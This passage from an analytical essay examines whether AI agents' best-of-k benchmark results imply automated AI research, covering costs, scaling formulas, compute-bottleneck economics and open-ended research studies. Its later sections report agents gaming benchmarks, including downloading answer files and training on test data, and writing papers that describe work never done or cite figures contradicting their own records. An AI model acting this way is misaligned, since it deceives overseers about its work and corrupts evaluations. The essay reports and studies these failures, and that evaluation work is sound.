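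Even when both sides have the same time limit, its length can decide which one wins. In the 2024 RE-Bench results, agents led at two hours and people led at eight. Bespoke Labs found a similar reversal between two agents. GPT-6 Astra had the higher average hidden test score for about three hours, and then Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. The main measure in the Bespoke Labs benchmark averages the score over the whole run, so early progress counts for more. On that measure, Fable had a narrow lead by hour 22. Astra would therefore be the better choice for a three-hour job, but Fable would probably be better for one that lasts a full day.

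The number of submissions is a poor basis for matching. Among the models Bespoke Labs tested, those that submitted more often did not score higher. Some models tested several variants privately before submitting one, while others used submissions as their main way of testing.

### What eight sessions cost

At the prices that Brilliantov and colleagues give, a 24-hour Malena session with GLM 5.2 costs about $36 to $97, of which $12.12 is for the model and the rest for the processor. Eight sessions cost about $290 to $780.

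Suppose that a machine learning engineer costs $100 an hour and works for eight hours. The engineer also needs a processor and may leave programs running overnight, so the total includes the same 24 hours of rental and comes to $824 to $885. Eight agent sessions cost less at either rental price, but only about $110 less at the higher one.

| Assumed hourly wage | One person's day, with processor | Malena sessions for the same money |
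|---|---|---|
| $50 | $424 to $485 | 5 to 12 |
| $100 | $824 to $885 | 9 to 23 |
| $200 | $1,624 to $1,685 | 17 to 45 |

Experts may well cost more than $100 an hour. Labenz put the labour cost of a person in RE-Bench at 15 times that of an agent. An eight-hour agent run used $123 of tokens, so a person would cost about $1,850, or roughly $230 an hour. The transcript of The Cognitive Revolution gives the pay as $855, but this doesn't fit the ratio and is probably missing a digit. Eight agent runs would cost slightly more than one expert at $100 an hour, but only about half as much as one at $230.

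Including hardware narrows the cost gap between the person and the agent, because it adds the same amount to both. Rank and colleagues assume that renting an H100 costs up to $3 an hour. At that price, a RE-Bench task with six H100s adds $144 to each eight-hour attempt, so the person costs about 7.5 times as much as the agent instead of 15 times.

Choosing the result can also cost money. If the engineer spends an hour reading the code of the best few submissions, eight Malena sessions cost $390 to $880. At the higher rental price, that is almost as much as the person's day costs.

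These calculations compare numbers of attempts, but more attempts may not produce a better submission, as the tests with three parallel Malena sessions showed. If eight sessions are no better than one, it makes sense to buy only one, which costs between a ninth and a twenty-third as much as the person's day. Nobody has tested people on these competitions with a one-day limit, so it is unknown whether paying for agent sessions or for a person's day would produce the better model.

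### What evaluators and developers report

Recent benchmarks usually describe the agent's side of the comparison well. Rank and colleagues give the time limit, the hardware, the number of runs and the cost. They averaged three runs for the leading agents but could afford only one for many others, and their table marks the difference. WeirdML states that it takes the best score from five submissions and averages that score over about five runs per task. Bespoke Labs states that the hidden test score comes from the submission with the best validation score.

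Developers' reports vary more. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting both figures shows that Astra's lead doesn't come from retries, since Astra solved more tasks on its first attempt than Sol did within four.

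According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials at maximum effort, unless the card notes otherwise. Competitors' scores come from those companies' own reports, and Anthropic did not rerun the tests. A difference in score between two companies' models may therefore partly reflect their scaffolds. R&D World reported that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic switched scaffolds.

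The human budget is the item most often missing. WeirdML only estimates how long a person would need. Bespoke Labs scores agents against a strong reference solution but doesn't state how many hours that solution took. Google DeepMind's RE-Bench results for Gemini 3.1 Pro also omit the agent's budget.

Some developers now rely less on head-to-head scores to judge whether a model could automate research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model remains well below the company's own researchers and engineers. It covers the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of how much it speeds up research, its place on a trend in capabilities, and tests by METR and other outside groups. This evidence may be closer to real research than a score on a timed task, but an overall judgement has no single value of k, and outsiders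 can't recalculate it with a different budget.

### A reporting standard

A comparison between agents and people should state:

1. **The question:** whether the claim is about the skill of one agent, the result for a given price or the capacity of an organisation.
2. **The agent:** the backbone, the scaffold, the reasoning effort and any prompts to continue.
3. **The attempts:** k, the length of each attempt, the hardware and the result at k = 1.
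4. **The selection:** who chose the result, on which data, and what feedback the agent saw while working.
5. **The people:** who they were, how many took part, how long they worked, what tools and feedback they had, and whether the figure is an average or a best-of-k.
6. **The cost:** model use, hardware and wages, including discarded attempts and the time spent checking results.
7. **The uncertainty:** the number of repeated runs, an interval for the difference, and how the evaluators handled failures and cheating.

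The main claim of PostTrainBench, 23.2% for the best agent against 51.1% for the developers' models, meets much of this standard.

| Item | PostTrainBench's main claim |
|---|---|
| Question | Closest to skill under a tight budget, but the human side had a different task |
| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the highest of 22 averages |
| Attempts | k = 1, averaged over three runs; up to ten hours on one H100 |
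| Selection | The agent chose its final model and could run the test's scoring script while working |
| People | Expert teams at the developers; working hours and number of discarded versions not stated |
| Cost | At most about $57 per attempt for the agent; thousands of processor hours for the developers |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 1.8 points across runs; flagged runs received the untrained model's score |

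The $57 figure is based on the assumption that the quoted price for model use, $600 to $750, covers all 28 pairs. That seems likely, because a published attempt by the similar Claude Opus 4.5 cost only $4.62.

The way the agent selected its model makes its result look better than it would on new questions. In that published attempt, the agent scored its models on 150 of the 164 HumanEval problems before choosing one to submit. The human side of the comparison is the weakest part, because developers try many versions before they release one, so their 51.1% is also the best of an unknown number of attempts.

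A fuller version of the claim would read: "With up to ten hours on one processor, and at a cost of at most about $57 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 trained small models to an average of 23.2% on tests it could consult while working. The developers' general-purpose versions of those models, which expert teams built with far more computing time, averaged 51.1%."

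## Judging what the results imply for automated research at scale

A company that can run one copy of an agent can run thousands, so if many cheap attempts at a task beat one expert, an AI company could seemingly automate its own research by making enough attempts. AI systems would then do the research that leads to better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Part of this may already be happening. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, in a report commissioned by Anthropic that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously had in two, and that AI help with coding caused 80% of the acceleration.

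The inference from best-of-k results to automated research needs four conditions:

1. Someone, or some program, can reliably tell a good result from a bad one.
2. Each attempt needs little computing power.
3. The gains continue when k grows to thousands.
4. The results add up, so that later work can use what earlier work found.

Kaggle and RE-Bench tasks suit best-of-k sampling and tree search because each task has a metric and an attempt needs at most a few processors for a day or so. High scores on them are weaker evidence about research that has no metric, or about experiments that need thousands of processors.

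### How scores grow with more workers

AIRA2 provides the best data on the third condition, because its designers varied both the number of workers (agents with a processor each) and the running time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted this formula to the results with Gemini 3.0 Pro:

P(N, t) = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

P is the average percentile on the 30 competitions, N is the number of workers and t is the time in hours. The logarithms are base 10. The first part of the formula converts g, which can grow without limit, to a scale from 0 to 100.

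For one worker and 24 hours, the two logarithms are log(64.1) = 1.807 and log(5.854) = 0.767. This gives g = 1.35 and a percentile of 57.4. With eight workers, the second logarithm rises to 1.600, g to 2.81, and the percentile to 73.8.

| Workers | Hours | Processor-hours | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
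| 8 | 24 | 192 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 4 | 72 | 288 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 72 | 576 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

After 24 hours, eight workers were 15 points ahead of one, but at equal processor time (the first two rows) they led by only 3. Most of the 15 points therefore came from the extra processor time.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of processor-hours, C, among N workers running for t hours each. The terms 4.854N and 2.631t enter it symmetrically, and when the product of N and t is fixed, g is largest when the two terms are equal, at N = √(0.542 × C). Four times as many processor-hours therefore call for twice as many workers, each running for twice as long. For 24 processor-hours, the best split is four workers for six hours, with a predicted percentile of 61.0. For 192, it is ten workers for about 19 hours, but the exact split hardly matters near the optimum, and the prediction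 for eight workers and 24 hours is almost the same.

There are several reasons not to trust the formula for large numbers of workers. It predicts that a thousand workers would reach 86.6 in a day and that ten thousand would reach 89.2.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues never ran more than eight workers. Even within that range, the formula predicts that eight workers would be 3.6 points ahead of four after 72 hours, but in the runs they were half a point behind.

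The researchers also assumed a formula that approaches 100 as the workers or hours increase, and some competitions don't fit it. In the competition to predict New York taxi fares, the eight workers reached a percentile of 37.5 after three hours and 37.0 after 72. In the one to detect toxic comments, they went from 8.1 to 8.4. More time didn't fix whatever held the agents back in these competitions, and there is no particular reason to expect that more workers would.

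The formula's constants change with the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers kept 4.854, which they think depends on how the workers cooperate, and refitted the other two constants using runs with one and two workers. They report a typical error of 3.6 points when predicting the results for eight workers. But the refitted formula gives 62, 82 and 87 at 3, 24 and 72 hours, while the actual results were 71.7, 81.5 and 83.1. The newer model improved faster at first and then slowed down more than the formula predicts, so extending the curve beyond 72 hours would probably overstate its progress.

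Finally, the formula describes workers that build on each other's solutions. In the same experiments, independent attempts levelled off after about nine hours, so the formula can't be used to predict the best result from 1,000 independent attempts.

Even if the formula were right, adding processors would raise scores slowly. Eight workers with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 81.5 in a day. According to the formula, matching that with Gemini 3.0 Pro would take about 66 workers, and so roughly eight times as many processors.

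Independent attempts have even weaker returns if scores are normally distributed. The best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and doubling that gain takes about 3,000 attempts. A commenter on joelbkr's essay expected somewhat worse than logarithmic returns from methods like best-of-k and was interested only in methods that scale better. RE-Bench scores rose faster than they would under a normal distribution, but only over a much smaller range of k.

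### When each attempt is a large experiment

Running more copies of an agent does not add processors for their experiments. If an attempt includes training a model, k attempts need k times as much training compute. This is feasible when a run takes ten minutes on one processor, but impossible when a single run takes most of a company's hardware for weeks.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 processor-hours to find a better training method, and testing one method at full size takes 1,000. It can test ten methods at full size and keep the best. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Or the laboratory can test many more methods on smaller models and hope that the winner also works at full size. If small-scale and full-size scores have a correlation of c, the expected gain at full size is c times the gain in the small test,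 with both measured in standard deviations.

| Processor-hours per test | Number of tests | Gain in the test itself | Correlation needed to match ten full-size tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.54 | – |

The value of mass sampling in this kind of research depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Ten thousand tiny tests would be twice as useful as ten full-size ones if the correlation between small and full-size results were 0.8, but half as useful if it were 0.2. Kaggle results provide little evidence about this correlation, because the agent trains its final model at the same scale as the models it tested.

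More processors also can't make a single experiment arbitrarily short. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some training steps have to wait for earlier ones. With more hardware, a laboratory can run more experiments at once, but if each round takes a week and depends on the previous round's results, ten rounds still take ten weeks.

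Trammell's other concern is duplicated work, since two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Copies of one model tend to share their biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This is the problem of correlated attempts again, but researchers must also divide the work and combine the results.

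Agents have some advantages over people in working in parallel, since a new copy can start with everything another copy knows, and agents can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel. The proposed test gives larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measures their progress over a fixed period. AIRA2's comparison of one to eight workers is a small version of this test.

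### Whether computing power would stop an acceleration

Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have debated whether limited computing power would prevent a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems keep improving AI software on a fixed amount of hardware.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptical argument before disagreeing with it. Machine learning is an experimental subject, experiments need computing power, and ideas get harder to find, so extra researchers eventually have nothing to run their experiments on. Economists express this with a standard production formula:

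Y = [½K^q + ½L^q]^(1/q)

Here K is computing power, L is the amount of research labour and Y is the pace of progress, all relative to today. The number q measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If q is negative, each input limits what the other can do. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^q shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/q).

| q | Maximum pace with today's hardware |
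|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

The research group Epoch AI used an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a q of about −0.4. It argued that this much dependence on hardware would end an acceleration before software became ten times as efficient.

Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The factory estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same hardware.

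A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that the compute these need doesn't fall because the largest models keep growing. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but the number of researchers was also growing fast, which could have hidden a partial limit. Forethought puts q between −0.2 and 0 and gives a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) within a year on fixed hardware.

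In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which equals 1/(1 − q). They used data on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. An elasticity above 1 means that labour can replace computing power well enough to avoid a strict limit.

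Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When computing power was measured directly, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58. When it was measured by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if one could replace the other. But over the same period, an experiment that size became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew so quickly.

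The data can't show which of the two versions is correct. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis titled *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

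Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI labour could replace human labour fast enough to sustain an acceleration in research. The model leaves out experiments and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power. The acceleration sustains itself only if both give a return above 1. For efficiency, doubling the cumulative research effort must more than double the amount of AI research labour on the same hardware. For capability, the same doubling must more than double the pace research could reach with unlimited AI labour while people still do the remaining tasks.

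Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were high enough for acceleration in 49% of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. The model doesn't include the computing that experiments need, so the 49% can't be used to dismiss the sceptics' objection. A shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration even where both returns are high enough.

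In older models of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes instead that copies of an AI model can't do tasks beyond that model's ability. Under this assumption, best-of-k sampling can't solve those tasks however large k is, because pass@k stays at zero when each attempt has no chance of success.

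Both sides could be right, because progress could speed up a great deal even if computing power is a bottleneck. Even the sceptics' value of −0.4 allows a sixfold speed-up. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to be a bottleneck but thought progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, partly because AI could design better experiments and run them at smaller scales. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers a speed-up of more than 3 times easily possible over a year, and one of 30 times out of reach without a major new approach.

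*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the opposite case, a laboratory with today's computing power but far fewer researchers and much less time to think between experiments. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress than a real one should also expect a laboratory with many more and faster researchers to make much more. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but adding researchers could help less than removing them hurts, as the production formula predicts when q is negative.

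### Research with a reliable check

Mass search has worked best where a computer can check the answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

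The check is so important because, when successes are rare, even a small error rate can let through many more bad results than good ones. Suppose each of 10,000 attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct proof. There is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and a proof checker will identify any that do. Now suppose the attempts produce research papers with the same success rate, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. On average, the judge will accept one good paper and 100 bad ones, which someone will still have to sort.

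The Navier–Stokes result is strong evidence that a large group of agents can solve a problem that people could not. It is weaker evidence about the value of increasing k, because nobody has reported what 1,000 agents would have achieved, and 10,000 agents working together are not the same as 10,000 independent attempts. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the direction. Mathematics also avoids the computing bottleneck described above, since testing a proof doesn't involve training a model.

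Machine learning research is harder to check, even when there is a metric. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research papers, with three runs per task and eight processors for about 72 hours. AIRA2 beat the best published result recorded in the benchmark on 11 tasks. The researchers then read the code and found no problems with six of the 11.

Four of those six involved predicting molecular properties, and AIRA2 reduced the error on these by 8% to 29%. The other two were forecasting demand for shared rides and working out what a pronoun refers to. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the methods, such as averaging several models, as typical of Kaggle competitions rather than fundamental breakthroughs. Still, beating six published records without human help is a real, if modest, research result.

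The five doubtful successes varied in seriousness. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the answers from the benchmark's public code repository and got a perfect score, against a record of 0.78. On another task, it trained on the test data. On a third, it used a model that had probably been trained on the test problems, and on the last two it chose models that other researchers had already trained for almost the same task. Without the audit, AIRA2's count of broken records would have been nearly twice as high. A laboratory running thousands of attempts would need to automate that audit too.

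AI agents have also made progress on AI safety where they could measure the problem. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This work meets the first two conditions because the faults could be scored and small models take little compute to train.

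### Research that is hard to judge

A laboratory also has to decide which projects are worth starting, and there is no test score for that. Baig, Joren and Benton studied this kind of judgement in August 2026 with *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

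A judge like this gets little value from a large number of ideas. Suppose 16 proposals compete in a knockout tournament with four rounds. If the judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time, the best one wins the tournament only 13% of the time. At 77%, it wins 35% of the time, and picking at random would give 6%. (This treats every comparison as equally hard, although the best proposal might be easy to tell from a terrible one.)

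Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Astra scored below chance, and two other new models scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten points, so the results don't show that judgement is getting worse. But the new models were much stronger by most other measures, and any large improvement in judgement should have been visible.

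A clear metric isn't always enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. This first version covers only one human invention, so the figure could be quite different for another. The result still suggests that improving a given program and inventing a new method are different abilities.

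*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had agents carry out whole research projects, giving them the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors clearly rejected both results. The agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish and were bad at abandoning dead ends. A companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that benchmarks have encouraged talk of imminent self-improvement because they contain only narrow tasks with verifiable answers.

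The larger study is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up. The researchers set no time limit and restarted an agent up to five times if it assessed its own work as incomplete.

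None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. An automated judge failed 114 for integrity, most often because a paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and the other six agents on none. The judge also ran on GPT-6 Astra, which may have helped that agent. Even so, the agents' results differed widely, so the integrity failures may not persist.

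Zero successes out of 135 papers is consistent with a small chance of success. If each paper had a 2% chance of meeting the conditions, all 135 would fail about 7% of the time. With that chance, a laboratory that commissioned 100 papers would get two good ones on average, but it would have to find them among 98 others, many of which report false results in a convincing form.

The fourth condition, that results add up, also looks harder to meet in real projects. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 requests from researchers' sessions with AI agents, along with all the half-finished files in their projects. The best of seven models met every requirement on 66.2% of tasks. Three others met the basic requirements on about 69% of tasks, but only 28% to 40% when the checks also covered earlier decisions and the contents of existing files. These agents often delivered work that was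 acceptable by itself but did not fit the project.

Such errors accumulate. If each of a project's ten steps had a 66.2% chance of success and nobody corrected the mistakes, the whole project would succeed less than 2% of the time. In practice, people do correct them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 30, 2026) reports that people at AI companies still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, even where agents propose and test ideas themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says self-improvement may fizzle out early, partly because feedback and evaluation methods can't grow fast enough at the required quality.

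### Warning signs

Three measurements would be better evidence of automated research than a high best-of-k score.

Rising single-attempt scores are the simplest sign of progress toward automated research, because a gain at k = 1 doesn't depend on a reliable judge or on the money for thousands of experiments. Scores on timed tasks have already risen this way. On RE-Bench, o1-preview almost never matched the average expert, while Claude Opus 4.6 almost always does. A test this close to its maximum can't show much further progress, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The scores to follow now are those on open-ended work, such as the share of papers in *Into the Unknown* that meet all the scientists' conditions. That share is currently zero, and a rise to even 10%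 would be important.

A shrinking selection gap would mean that agents can recognise their own best work, provided the candidates don't become fewer or worse. The gap is already small on Kaggle tasks, at about four percentile points for AIRA2. For open-ended research, evaluators could ask experts to choose the best of an agent's ten projects and compare their choice with the agent's. A TASTE score close to the human 77% would be a related sign of this ability.

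The third sign is that gains found in small experiments carry over to larger ones. An evaluator could take the agents' best method for training a small model, apply it to models 10 and 100 times as large, and measure how much of the improvement remains. If most of it does, thousands of small experiments can replace many large ones, and computing power limits research much less than the sceptics think. If the improvement disappears, a laboratory with thousands of agents will still have to wait for its few large training runs. The methods that reduced deception and sycophancy in small open models would be good candidates for this test.
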